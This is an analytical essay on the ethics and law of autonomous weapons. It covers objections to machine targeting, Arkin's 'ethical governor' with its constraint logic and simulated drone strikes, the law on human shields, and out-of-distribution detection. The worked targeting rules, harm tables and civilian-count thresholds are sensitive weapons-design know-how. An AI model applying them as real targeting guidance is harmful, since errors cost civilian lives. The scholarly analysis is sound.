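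A soldier who spares the six civilians only because he is afraid of prison is a harder case for this view. Armies count on that fear, and it is one reason they have military courts. We may think less of the soldier, but it would be strange to say that he wronged the civilians. This suggests that reasons matter more for judging the soldier than for judging what he did.

The philosophers could reply that the frightened soldier can at least respond to moral reasons, and might do so when nobody is watching. That is a real advantage, but it is one of behaviour, and they have already assumed that the machine behaves perfectly. Our unease about the sociopath may likewise come from expecting him to do something terrible sooner or later, an expectation that is hard to set aside even though the example requires it.

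The argument is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the machine is only a tool. Nobody asks whether a Tomahawk missile has the right reasons, because only the crew's reasons count. Anyone who objects that the aircraft lacks reasons must therefore hold that it really chooses whom to kill. The three philosophers accept this. On their account, a landmine that could pick its victims would be open to an objection that doesn't apply to an ordinary mine, though it might still be the better weapon if it spared civilians.

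The three philosophers don't treat the objection as absolute, because they allow that a machine's greater accuracy could outweigh its lack of reasons. The machine may gather facts better and react faster than a human, even if it understands nothing about morality. Philosophical Disquisitions gives the hypothetical example of a human soldier who attacks the wrong target 20% of the time and a machine that does so 5% of the time. Over 100 attacks, using the soldier would mean 15 more attacks on the wrong target.

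Purves and Jenkins returned to the subject with the ethicist Michael Skerker in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. They admit that critics have struggled to explain why it matters whether a machine or a person kills a soldier. They suggest that soldiers accept being targets for other soldiers, who can understand the value of a life, but have not accepted being targets for machines. Robert Sparrow, who had earlier argued that nobody could be responsible for such killings, wrote in *Robots and Respect* that the case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit. He still objected that such targeting fails to respect the enemy's humanity.

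These versions are about the people targeted, so the machine's lack of motives matters less. Oddly, though, they imply that the launcher's crew would have a complaint if software picked them out but not if a distant sailor typed their position into a cruise missile. The crew would die in the same way, and the sailor would never see them either. Defenders have to say that the sailor's decision gives the crew something they are owed, even though they will never know about it.

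### Whether the law requires a human judge

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with Sharkey, Sparrow and Jürgen Altmann in 2009. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) argues that the law already contains the requirement the others defend on moral grounds. In his view, the rules on distinction and proportionality require attackers to consider the lives at stake as well as to produce certain results, and only a responsible human can do the considering. He concludes that a person must make an informed decision about every use of lethal force.

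Asaro illustrates this with the ICRC's guidance on when civilians lose their protection by taking a direct part in the fighting. The civilian's act must be likely to do enough harm, must cause it directly, and must be meant to support one side against the other. A villager who helps load the missile probably meets all three conditions, while one who sells the crew bread does not. A villager who guides the truck along the track might be helping it reach a firing position or might just want it out of the way. Asaro contrasts such conditions with the rules of chess, which players can apply without interpreting them.

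The argument so far shows only that the task is difficult. But Asaro says that whether a machine could make these decisions well is an empirical question, and whether it should make them at all is a separate moral one. He says that "no measure of performance" should persuade us to replace human judgement in a system of justice, and that even a process measurably better than people needs human review before it kills.

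The treaty gives Asaro some support, because proportionality depends on the harm an attacker expects, which implies that somebody has considered that harm. The drafters also assumed that people would plan attacks, but nothing else could in 1977, so the assumption does not show that they meant to require it. A commander who thinks carefully about the valley before launch has arguably done what Article 57 requires. Asaro considers his stricter requirement implicit in the law and wants a new treaty to make it explicit.

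Governments agree with him only in part. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) note in *Meaningful Human Command* that the Geneva experts have replaced the phrase "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new phrase makes human judgement explicit, but "context-appropriate" leaves open how often people must exercise it, and the September 2026 report doesn't require it for every attack.

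Asaro thinks the person who approves targets needs time, training and information, and must be accountable. Someone who has to approve a fast stream of targets may be no better than an automaton.

The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (2016) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the rule of law. He says people administer law badly because they are biased, weak-willed and easily exhausted, and he thinks we could build robots to apply it impartially. He distinguishes law as a set of unambiguous rules from law whose application is open to dispute. Automation suits the first kind much better, and the question of whether harm is "excessive" belongs to the second. A machine would at least apply one reading of the word consistently, but if that reading were wrong, every aircraft with the same software would repeat the mistake.

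In *Double elevation*, Kalpouzos (2020) defends a law of war that cannot be reduced to an algorithm because it depends on the emotion and imagination of people judging a particular situation. Unlike Asaro, he doubts that calling for a ban is the best way to protect this kind of law.

### Accepting machines that make mistakes

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) defend some autonomous weapons without claiming that the machines judge anything or relying on the total number of lives saved. They start from ordinary engineering, where a bridge has to meet what they call a tolerance level, a required degree of reliability that takes account of cost, benefit and who bears the risk. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys a well-built bridge, perhaps nobody is to blame. For some products, one failure is little evidence that the product is substandard. A malaria drug may be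 acceptable if it makes no more than one patient in 1,000 hallucinate, so regulators have to look at many patients to know whether it meets the standard.

A bridge has no moral judgement, and people trust it with their lives because it is reliable. If weapons are like bridges in this way, their lack of judgement is not a sufficient reason to forbid them. Simpson and Müller think the main question is whether a weapon redistributes risk fairly. They think some autonomous weapons would pass this test. The villagers near the launcher never agreed to the attack, while the pilot is safer for staying at home. By their test, it would matter a great deal whether the autonomous aircraft put the villagers in more danger than a crewed one would have.

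They also reject Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers. Adults who arm children, such as Joseph Kony of the Lord's Resistance Army, are responsible for the killings that follow. By the same reasoning, those who deploy a machine that is not quite competent are responsible for what it does.

Asaro could answer that a bridge doesn't pick out the people it kills. In practice, a tolerance level is also useful only if somebody can count the failures. Investigators can count the lorries that software mistook for launchers, but they can't count disproportionate attacks until they agree on which attacks were disproportionate.

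### Which objections depend on performance

The objections differ in what would happen to them if machines became much better.

| Objection | If machines performed much better |
| --- | --- |
| Software can't recognise civilians or read intentions | It would fall |
| Moral judgement can't be reduced to rules | It might remain true, but would matter little if learned systems judged well |
| Software can't weigh lives against military advantage | It would weaken, as far as people agree on the right answers |
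| A machine can't act for the right reasons | It would stand, but better results could outweigh it |
| The law requires a human decision on each use of force | It would stand unless states changed or rejected that reading of the law |
| Killing by machine disrespects the person killed | It would stand |

*In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* requires only that machines do better than the average human soldier. The roboticist Ronald Arkin hopes to reach that standard by building the laws of war into the software. Sharkey would rather spend the money on finding out where soldiers' ethical reasoning fails and training them better.

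If the machine attacked the wrong target less often than a human, keeping the human because of the objections in the last three rows would mean more innocent deaths. Asaro's answer is to use the better software as an adviser and leave the decision to a person. This could keep much of the benefit when the data link works, there is enough time, and the person takes good advice. When an enemy has jammed the link, the aircraft can only attack by itself or hold fire, and Asaro's principle requires it to hold fire even if the launcher then escapes.

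## The view that combat judgement can be engineered

Unlike Asaro, Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology would let software attack by itself once it breaks the law of war less often than soldiers do. His book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* is based on the hypothesis that robots can behave more ethically on the battlefield than humans currently do. He doesn't claim that software will understand death or act for the right reasons. His claim is about conduct, so in principle someone could test it.

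### Why a machine might behave better than a soldier

Arkin explained in The World (2013) that his research assumes war is inevitable and that armies will eventually use autonomous systems in it. Anyone who accepts both assumptions should compare autonomous weapons with the soldiers who would otherwise do the fighting. Campaigners for a ban hope to make the second assumption false.

Arkin explained why he expected machines to do better than people in a chapter of *Perspectives on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2017). A robot has no anger or fear and doesn't need to protect itself, so when it is unsure about a target it can wait, or go closer and risk destruction. Engineers can also try to design out "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin cites this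 as a possible factor in the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Computers can combine data from many sensors faster than people can, and a robot working alongside soldiers could report their crimes, which might deter some crimes.

Some of these reasons are stronger than others. A drone pilot in Nevada is already safe, so the point about self-protection favours uncrewed aircraft in general more than autonomous ones. Software can also show a form of scenario fulfilment. The US Air Force's experimental recogniser, described earlier, reported high confidence even when it was usually wrong.

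Speed distinguishes autonomous aircraft from remotely piloted ones. In the U.S. Army's *Seeking the ethical robot*, Arkin asks what a weapon should do if it detects a school bus in the last seconds before impact, with no time to contact its operator. Onboard software might be able to respond in time when a remote pilot might not.

Arkin accepts that some systems will fail. According to the Naval Postgraduate School, he asks whether they would make fewer mistakes than people. Answering that requires knowing how often people make them. Arkin drew on a US Army mental-health team's survey of soldiers' and marines' battlefield ethics, but *Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making* points out that the team wrote its questions from scratch and had no earlier results for comparison. The survey suggested that conduct could improve, but it doesn't show how reliable a machine would have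 to be to outdo soldiers. The team recommended training in battlefield ethics, which is closer to Sharkey's remedy than to Arkin's.

### How the ethical governor checks an attack

Communications of the ACM reports that Arkin received a three-year, $300,000 grant from the US Army Research Office to turn his hypothesis into a design. The best-known part of the design is the "ethical governor", named after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. One program controls the aircraft and proposes attacks. The governor sits between that program and the weapons and can block or change a proposed attack.

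Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe the governor as largely a bolt-on component. It checks a proposed attack the same way regardless of what produced the proposal. Engineers could therefore try to put hand-written limits around a learned policy.

People write these limits as constraints, each with a plain-language description, a record of the law or order it comes from, an on/off switch, and a logical condition that a computer can evaluate. Prohibitions define when the aircraft must not fire, and obligations define when its orders require an attack. The prohibitions taken from the law of war stay in place from one mission to the next, and operators need "two-key" permission to change them. Operators load each mission's rules of engagement separately.

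The governor fires only if a proposed attack passes five checks:

1. Someone has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and there is a military need.
2. The software has identified the target with enough certainty. People set the required level before the mission.
3. No active prohibition applies.
4. At least one obligation applies.
5. A separate routine can find a way to attack that keeps expected civilian harm within a limit.

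In symbols, the aircraft may fire only if

*A* ∧ *D* ∧ ¬(*F*₁ ∨ *F*₂ ∨ …) ∧ (*O*₁ ∨ *O*₂ ∨ …) ∧ *P*

where *A* is the first check, *D* the identification, each *F* a prohibition, each *O* an obligation and *P* the last check. (The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not".) If any part is false, the governor withholds fire. The fourth check makes this stricter than the law, because an enemy soldier whom the aircraft could lawfully attack is still safe from it if no order calls for the attack.

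The first check is partly an answer to Sparrow's worry that nobody would be responsible. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) presents a prototype program that advises operators about their responsibility before a mission. Recording who is responsible doesn't remove the problem of mistakes that nobody could have foreseen.

For the fifth check, the routine starts with the weapon most effective against the target and tries different release positions. It discards positions that would break a prohibition and keeps the one with the least expected harm. If the expected harm is still too high, it tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon is acceptable, the aircraft doesn't attack.

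To determine how much harm is too much, the prototype uses a table that lists each target's military importance from 1 to 5.

| Military importance of the target | Most collateral damage the prototype accepts |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

The designers called these values purely hypothetical, but any working version would need something similar, and the table replaces the word "excessive" in Additional Protocol I. For the launcher outside the village, the importance rating could determine whether the six civilians live. If an officer rated launchers at 5 before take-off because they can hit cities, the aircraft would apply that rating even to an empty launcher on its way to be repaired, unless someone had written a rule to distinguish it from a loaded one.

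The routine also stops at the first weapon that passes. If a large bomb would kill one civilian and the table allows this, the routine never checks whether a smaller missile would have killed nobody. That doesn't fit well with the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of "double intention", which Arkin wanted the governor to follow. The principle requires attackers to reduce civilian deaths as far as possible and to give something up to do so. Engineers could make the routine compare all the weapons, but they would have to specify how much lower a chance of destroying the target the aircraft should accept to spare one civilian.

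### Enemy soldiers at a funeral

Arkin's laboratory tested the governor in the MissionLab robot simulator. In one scenario, loosely modelled on a real event, a drone flies a set route over an area containing two zones where it may attack. Its permitted targets are groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, all of fairly low importance. For the demonstration, the researchers made the drone's control program propose an attack on every enemy it identified.

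In the first zone, the drone comes across enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery, and the control program proposes an attack. The governor turns the sensor and mission data into a list of statements: the target is inside the zone, the software has identified it, it is a group of soldiers, and it is close to a cultural landmark. It then compares the list with the constraints. One prohibition, based on the protection of cultural property, applies when both of these are true:

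*target identified* AND *target close to a cultural landmark*

Both are true here because the researchers had classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the third check fails. The governor blocks the attack without going on to check the obligations or the table of acceptable harm, and it passes the reason on to the human commander.

The scenario ends with the soldiers still in the cemetery. We can still work out what would happen if they left, because the governor rebuilds its list and rechecks the constraints each time the control program proposes an attack.

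| Where the soldiers are | What the governor does |
| --- | --- |
| In the cemetery, inside the zone | Blocks the attack because of the landmark |
| On a road away from the cemetery, inside the zone | Moves on to the obligations and the expected harm |
| Beyond the edge of the zone | Blocks the attack because the target is outside the mission area |

On the road, the governor would allow the attack if the orders required attacks on groups of soldiers and the routine found an acceptable way to carry it out. It would do so even if the soldiers were still walking in the funeral procession with the dead man's family, because the constraint protects the cemetery, not funerals. The software would count relatives only in its estimate of civilian harm, and only if it detected them.

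A human pilot wouldn't necessarily do better, since enemy soldiers remain lawful targets while they mourn. But a pilot who held fire in the cemetery out of respect for the funeral would have the same reason to hold fire on the road.

In a second scenario, the governor approves an attack. The drone, under orders to attack convoys, finds an enemy convoy between a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a parked taxi. The routine rejects release positions that would damage the hospital, which is prohibited, or the flats, which the target isn't important enough to justify. It selects a position that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi.

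These demonstrations were simulations in which the governor received labelled facts. Nobody tested whether a real sensor could distinguish a funeral party from a group of soldiers, or detect a person in the taxi. The runs show that the logic works as designed, but they can't confirm Arkin's hypothesis because they don't compare the governor with soldiers.

### Whether enforcing rules is moral judgement

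In a 2011 article, the philosopher Andreas Matthias objected that the governor only enforces rules of engagement and does no moral reasoning. Reisener and Lehr (2012) report in their German interview with him, *Andreas Matthias im Gespräch*, that he firmly rejects the idea of war drones that act morally. He told them that using autonomous war robots would be defensible only in an alternative universe.

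Matthias is right about what the program does. If someone replaced "cultural landmark" with "car park" in the constraint, the governor would protect car parks in the same way. A force also writes its own rules of engagement, so an army could load cruel ones. The permanent prohibitions would block some of these, unless someone with permission changed the prohibitions.

Arkin concedes in the UNODA chapter that robots do not have moral agency as philosophers understand it and won't for quite some time, if ever. He says that to a roboticist, autonomy only means delegating decisions to a machine that a person has programmed in advance. This puts him close to those who say that software executes rules and people decide. He hopes to engineer a reliable way of applying judgements that people have already made.

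He and his co-authors also argue that much of the compassion we want from soldiers is already in the law, for example in its protection of civilians and the wounded, and that a robot that strictly follows the law therefore exhibits compassion. This stretches the meaning of the word, but a wounded man whom the aircraft spares benefits whether or not we call it compassion.

"Ethical governor" is probably a misleading name, but this does little to weaken Arkin's claim that such a machine could behave better than soldiers. Matthias's objection is stronger where the law leaves the answer to whoever applies it. Arkin told Robohub that the logic doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases. That is plausible for a ban on attacking hospitals, but much less so for proportionality, where the prototype replaces a judgement with a made-up table. Arkin's own UNODA chapter lists the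 general difficulties of programming ethics, including rules that are abstract, open to interpretation and in conflict with each other.

His laboratory also designed an "ethical adaptor", which restricts the robot after attacks that go badly. After each attack, the software compares the civilian harm it observes with the harm it predicted. If the harm is significantly worse than predicted, or if operators criticise the robot's conduct, the software raises a number called *V*guilt, though Arkin and colleagues note that the robot doesn't feel guilt. The number cannot come down during the mission. Once it passes a set maximum, the robot may not fire again until people have reviewed what happened, unless an operator explicitly takes responsibility for overriding the restriction.

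A limit like this could usefully stop a faulty aircraft from repeating a mistake, but it would not protect the first victims. The mistake might also go undetected. If the software mistook farmers for fighters before the attack, it may count them as dead fighters afterwards, and the number would go up only if a person or another source of information corrected the error.

### Where the facts come from

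A more practical objection is that the hard part is establishing the facts, such as whether the target is an enemy, whether the building is a hospital and whether the taxi has people in it. Once these are known, applying the constraints is fairly easy. Suppose an attack is lawful only if five statements are true, and the software is right about each one 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets all five right only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), even with perfect logic.

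Errors in different labels also have different effects. If the software fails to identify the soldiers, the drone holds fire, but if it fails to detect the cemetery, the condition for the prohibition is never met and the governor does not apply it.

Thresholds make this worse if engineers set the same one for every class. Requiring 95% certainty before classifying something as a launcher is cautious, but the same requirement for civilians is reckless because the calculation would leave out a figure that is 60% likely to be a child. The law requires treating a person as a civilian in cases of doubt, so a governor would need a very low threshold for anyone who might be one. It would then hold fire more often, sometimes because it mistook an object such as a scarecrow for a person.

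Arkin and colleagues acknowledge the dependence on labels. They explicitly assume that accurate identification is achievable, but admit that it was beyond the state of the art in most situations when they wrote. They expect machines to outperform people eventually, because machines can process data faster and draw on more sensors and viewpoints. Meanwhile, a robot that isn't certain enough could move to get a better view before shooting. This would help with a launcher half hidden by a wall, but probably not with the farmer and the fighter in the same clothes, because they would still look alike from another angle.

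The objection is also weaker for some labels than for others. In the cemetery, the drone can use a map and its own position to work out whether the target is inside the zone and whether it is near a listed landmark, although no map would have shown the six civilians beside the launcher. The UNODA chapter describes successful tests at the US Naval Postgraduate School of similar constraints, which kept uncrewed undersea vehicles out of forbidden areas during a search. Such constraints could be useful soon because they depend so little on recognising anything.

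In 2017, Arkin thought the technology might be feasible on the battlefield in a decade or two, or roughly 2027 to 2037. The drone-radar tests described earlier suggest that recognising targets in unfamiliar places was still a serious problem in 2025.

### Measuring whether a weapon is ready

Arkin has since turned to testing. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which he wrote with Wagner and colleagues, proposes "autonomous readiness levels" so that commanders would know how far to trust a weapon in a particular use. Two of the authors work for Lockheed Martin, and DARPA funded the research.

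Their method starts with the claim that the weapon acts ethically and breaks that claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to check against evidence. Evaluators then simulate many variations of one mission. The final score depends on how ethically difficult the mission is, what safeguards and capabilities the weapon has, and how it behaves in the simulations. A score of 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers mean it improves on that minimum. Evaluators can add letters for conduct beyond what the law requires.

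The letters partly concede Matthias's point, because they recognise moral concerns that the law doesn't cover. One example is an openly hostile child soldier. Shooting the child may be legal, but the letters ask whether another course of action is available. Another example is a lawful attack that kills the relatives of so many people that it produces a new generation of enemies.

Their example mission is the convoy between the hospital, the flats and the taxi. They describe the method but report no results, and part of the structure was still under development. Even a high score wouldn't show that a weapon behaves better than soldiers, because the scale measures improvement over a legal minimum. To test Arkin's hypothesis, someone would have to put soldiers and software through the same missions with the same information.

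*Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a Center for Naval Analyses study, takes a broader approach. It presents 565 possible risks as questions, drawn from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. Officials could turn the questions into contract requirements, and commanders could use them as a checklist before a mission. They cover matters that a governor cannot handle by itself, such as whether testers reproduced the conditions of the planned operation and whether the mission will last so long that earlier risk assessments no longer apply. If a contract requires software to recognise protected people, engineers still have to find a way to make it do so.

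AI models that describe pictures in words might help with the labels. The governor's designers had to decide in advance that cemeteries were landmarks, whereas such a model might describe a funeral on the road even if no engineer had listed funerals. The description could still be wrong, and the logic would treat it as fact. A good test would give a model and a group of military lawyers the same raw images and change one legally important detail at a time, such as whether a soldier has raised his hands. It would then check whether their answers change when they should. Giving the model written summaries that already identify the civilians would repeat the main weakness of the cemetery simulation.

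Reliability was also an issue in the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, in which the company held that current models aren't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Arkin could agree and still expect later systems to qualify, because the objection is to present performance. The Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Neither statement includes a standard for how reliable a model would have to be before it could do so.

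## Civilians used as cover and other situations the rules did not foresee

Even a weapon that performs well in tests will sometimes meet situations its designers never considered, and an enemy can create some of these on purpose. Suppose the crew has now parked the launcher against the wall of the village school. Two of the six civilians are standing in the yard, and the other four are under a roof, where the aircraft's camera can't see them.

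### The law on human shields

Article 51(7) of Additional Protocol I forbids using civilians to protect military objectives from attack. *Human Shields*, in the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, distinguishes active shielding (moving civilians to a military target) from passive shielding (moving the target to the civilians). Parking at the school is passive shielding if the crew did it for protection, but not if the engine failed there.

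Under Article 51(8), one side's use of shields doesn't release the other from its duties to civilians. The launcher is still a lawful target, but the attacker must take precautions and weigh the expected harm to all six people, just as if they were there by chance. The school also keeps its protection. When in doubt, attackers must presume that a school is not in military use, as Just Security notes, and a launcher outside doesn't prove that soldiers are using the building.

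This makes the programmer's task a little easier, because the aircraft doesn't have to determine why the crew parked there. The obligations to the civilians are the same whatever the reason.

Motive matters more when civilians choose to act as shields. Most lawyers agree that people keep their full protection if a force compels them to be shields or uses them without their knowledge. Lawyers disagree about whether a villager who stands beside the launcher hoping to stop the strike is taking a direct part in the fighting, which would remove the villager's protection.

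According to ICRC guidance quoted in Just Security, voluntary human shields may be taking a direct part in hostilities if they deliberately create a physical obstacle to a military operation, which is most likely in ground fighting. Some experts would also include people who create only a legal obstacle, by making the attack disproportionate. Bouchié de Belle disagrees in *Chained to cannons or wearing targets on their T-shirts*, arguing that voluntary shields are not taking a direct part and so remain civilians whom nobody may target.

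Nobody can physically stop a bomb by standing next to a launcher, so the ICRC's test would normally leave the villager protected from an air strike. Under the broader test, the attacker would need to know that the villager came freely and meant to protect the launcher. The legal scholar Janina Dill has pointed out that attackers often cannot know either, according to Just Security's *Human Shields in the (Updated) Dept of Defense's Law of War Manual*. Software that counted every civilian in full would therefore be safe under all these views, though it would sometimes hold fire when the broader test allowed an attack.

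### How the US manual changed

The first edition of the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, issued in June 2015, appeared to treat harm to human shields as irrelevant to proportionality, whether or not they had volunteered. The law professor Adil Haque objected in Just Security with an example. An attacker can strike a target from the north and kill 10 passers-by, or from the south and kill 20 civilians whom the enemy has forced to act as shields. If the target has little military value, the manual might have ruled out the northern attack but allowed the southern one, even though none of the civilians had done anything to lose their protection.

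The Pentagon's lawyers argued that if human shields could make an attack unlawful, enemies would have a reason to use them. Haque replied that killing the shields deters nobody, because the force that used them ends up no worse off than if it had used none. This is a good answer to the claim that killing shields punishes those who use them, but the enemy still gains an advantage whenever the attacker holds fire. Haque would address that by prosecuting the people responsible for using them.

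In December 2016 the department changed its position. As Haque read the new text, harm to shields could make an attack disproportionate, with two exceptions for volunteers. Some might count as taking a direct part in the fighting, and attackers could consider the enemy's responsibility when judging whether harm to volunteers was excessive. He rejected the second exception because proportionality compares civilian harm with military advantage, and the enemy's crime changes neither. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US War Manual Clarifies Rules on Human Shields*, the department's general counsel, Jennifer O'Connor, described the change more generously, writing that neither voluntary nor involuntary shields would count as taking a direct part in the fighting.

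The Department of Defense appears to have last revised its Law of War Manual in July 2023. The department's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* describes a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Haque had criticised the 2016 text for rejecting such a presumption. Under the new text, an autonomous aircraft's software can't treat "unknown person" as a class it is free to attack.

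### Two rules for the launcher at the school

Suppose an engineer is choosing between two rules. The two-civilian rule is "Attack if the match exceeds 0.9 and no more than two civilians are detected." The no-civilian rule is "Never attack if any civilian is detected." The software gives the launcher a match score of 0.95 and detects the two people in the yard.

| Situation | Two-civilian rule | No-civilian rule |
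| --- | --- | --- |
| All six civilians are in the open | Holds fire | Holds fire |
| Two are in the open and a roof hides four | Attacks | Holds fire |
| A roof hides all six | Attacks | Attacks |
| One civilian is beside a launcher about to fire on a city | Attacks | Holds fire |

At the school, the two-civilian rule allows an attack that may kill six people, although whoever wrote it meant to accept no more than two deaths. The no-civilian rule protects all six, but only because two of them happen to be in the yard, where the camera can see them. If each person independently had a one-in-three chance of being visible, the camera would miss all six about 9% of the time ((2/3)⁶ ≈ 0.088). The real figure would probably be much higher, because people in one classroom are hidden by the same roof and so their chances of being visible are not independent.

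In 2026 the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran. NDTV reports an estimate of 120 children killed, while Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) cites reports of more than 150 civilians killed, mostly children.

The no-civilian rule also makes any launcher with a visible civilian beside it immune from this aircraft. Enemy crews could discover this by noticing which launchers survive, and would then have a reason to keep a civilian nearby. Just Security's *A Squarable Circle?* discusses the same difficulty in human-shield law, where protecting shields can reward the people who use them. But the law permits an attack if the military advantage is great enough, so a crew with one hostage can't be sure of being safe.

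A fixed number removes that uncertainty. The two-civilian rule has the same weakness, but the crew now needs three hostages, so a more permissive rule could put more people in danger.

How much the crew gains from the hostage depends on what else the attacker can use. If the autonomous aircraft can report the launcher's position and a crewed aircraft can arrive ten minutes later, the hostage protects the crew only from the software, and a force might reasonably accept that. If nothing else can reach the launcher before it fires, the same rule could lead to deaths in the city.

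### What proportionality asks for

Neither rule accounts for the current value of destroying this launcher, which can change during the flight. The launcher may have fired its last missile, or a ceasefire may be due to start in an hour. In either case, the two-civilian rule would still accept two deaths. Engineers could add a table of target values, like the one in Arkin's ethical governor, but an officer would have to fill it in before take-off.

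The rules also leave out people whom the sensors haven't detected, though any sensible attacker would expect to find people inside a school during lessons. If *s* is the number of people seen, *u* the average number of unseen people to expect, and *k* the chance that the strike kills any one of them, then

expected deaths = *k*(*s* + *u*).

If *k* is 0.5 and there is a 30% chance that a class of 25 is behind the wall, then *u* is 7.5 and the expected number of deaths is about 4.8. Counting only the two people in the yard gives 1. On a Sunday, when the chance of a class might be 1%, the expected number is about 1.1, even though the camera could send the same picture on both days.

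The average also doesn't show how uneven the risk is, since most of the expected harm comes from the possibility of killing a dozen or so children at once. The treaty doesn't specify whether to treat a 30% chance of many deaths like a smaller but certain loss, and a commander might refuse to take the risk even if the average seemed acceptable.

Some of this information is available before launch. A commander can find out whether it is a school day and whether the school has closed because of the war, and an engineer can write a rule that assumes people are inside on weekdays, but only if someone has thought of schools in advance.

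### Three ways a rule can fail

The strike could go wrong for three reasons, each with a different remedy: nobody foresaw the situation, the sensors could not supply a fact the rule needed, or the rule was wrong for a case that the software recognised correctly.

| What went wrong | Example | What might help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody imagined the case | Inspectors are dismantling the launcher under a local truce, and no rule mentions inspectors | More varied tests, software that notices unfamiliar situations, or a person who can step in |
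| The sensors couldn't supply the fact | The rule limits the number of civilians, but a roof hides four of them | Another source of information, or a rule that uses something the sensors can detect |
| The rule gave the wrong answer | The software correctly counts one civilian and holds fire while the launcher prepares to hit a city | A different rule |

Investigators could often tell these apart by running the program again with the true facts. If they entered the correct count of six civilians at the school, the two-civilian rule would stop the attack, which would show that the sensors were at fault. In the case of the launcher about to hit the city, the software already had the right count, so investigators would have to ask the rule's author whether they had considered such a launcher. If the author had considered it and still ruled out the attack, that was a choice, perhaps a bad one;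 otherwise it was an oversight.

The difference affects who can be said to have decided. If the author foresaw the case and chose the outcome, it makes sense to say that a person decided and the software carried out the decision. This is much harder to say about the inspectors. The commander who launched the aircraft accepted that surprises were possible, but nobody chose to attack people who were taking a launcher apart. The school falls between the two, because a commander who knew that the village had roofs could have foreseen that the count would be too low.

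A rule can sometimes work without the missing fact. The camera can see a roof but not the people under it. Suppose that 10 out of 100 launchers have unseen civilians close by, and that 40 of the 100 are next to buildings, including 9 of those 10. A rule against attacking launchers next to buildings would prevent 9 of the 10 strikes that would have endangered unseen civilians, along with 31 that would not have. It would also give crews a reason to park next to buildings.

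### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Engineers have tried to make recognition software detect when a picture is unlike anything in its training data, which they call out-of-distribution detection. The simplest method, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel tested in a 2017 paper, treats a low value for the network's highest class score as a warning. Other methods compare the network's internal measurements of the new picture with those of its training pictures and raise a warning if they are far apart.

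The highest score is an unreliable guide because it can be high even for things that were absent from the network's training data, as it was with the US Air Force's experimental recogniser. Estimating how probable a picture is can also go wrong. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) trained models on small photographs of animals and vehicles and found that the models gave pictures of house numbers a higher probability than the kind of photograph they were trained on.

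Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared many methods in *OpenOOD v1.5*, using networks trained to recognise 1,000 classes of everyday objects. They measured how often a method rates a random unfamiliar picture as stranger than a random familiar one. Guessing would score 50%. Among methods that engineers can add to a finished network, the best scored about 96% when the unfamiliar pictures were very different from the training classes, but only about 78% when they were similar, which means getting roughly one pair in five wrong.

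Later methods have done somewhat better, and results from everyday photographs may not carry over to radar images of a valley. But the pattern matters for weapons because dangerous mistakes often involve similar objects. It is useful for software to recognise that a combine harvester is not a military vehicle, but it is harder to recognise this of a civilian crane lorry that looks like a launcher.

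The same team also ran a more realistic test, in which the software was supposed to accept familiar objects shown in unfamiliar styles and conditions. Performance fell considerably because the methods tended to reject these pictures too. An aircraft with this problem would treat an ordinary launcher in snow as unknown. This mistake is safer than attacking a crane lorry, but it could make the aircraft nearly useless in winter.

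None of this would necessarily help at the school, where the launcher looks like those in the training pictures and the wall and the two people look ordinary. The inspectors might also look like any other crew working on a vehicle. Nobody foresaw what they would be doing or why, but a detector that looks for unusual pictures may find nothing unusual in how they look.

### Holding fire and asking a person

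Once software can measure its own uncertainty, even roughly, engineers can make it hold fire when the uncertainty is too high. Trsek suggested that commanders set a required confidence level for each type of target, and that weapons attack only when they reach that level. He accepted that strict settings would make some missions fail. He also thought the scheme would make responsibility clear, because whoever accepted a lower confidence level would be responsible for the added risk.

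Trsek defined the risk of a mistake as the probability of misidentifying the target multiplied by the consequences. By this formula, the required confidence should also depend on where the target is, since mistaking a lorry for a launcher is likely to do more harm beside a school than in a desert. At the school, the target really is a launcher, so the aircraft would need to hold fire because of uncertainty about how many people were nearby. Its software would have to account for the possibility that six people were present when it had detected only two.

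Holding fire is also risky, because the launcher may escape or fire. An enemy who can keep the software uncertain also gains much the same protection as one who uses hostages. These risks are smaller if the aircraft can wait or look from another side, and larger if the missile is already upright.

The aircraft could instead refer the case to a person. An operator who sees inspectors in marked vests may understand at once what is happening, even though no rule mentions them. The operator can also reject a rule's result when it is plainly wrong. But if the aircraft sends the same picture of two people beside a roof, the operator can't see the other four either. Referral then helps only if the operator can get more information, perhaps by asking an intelligence officer whether the school is open.

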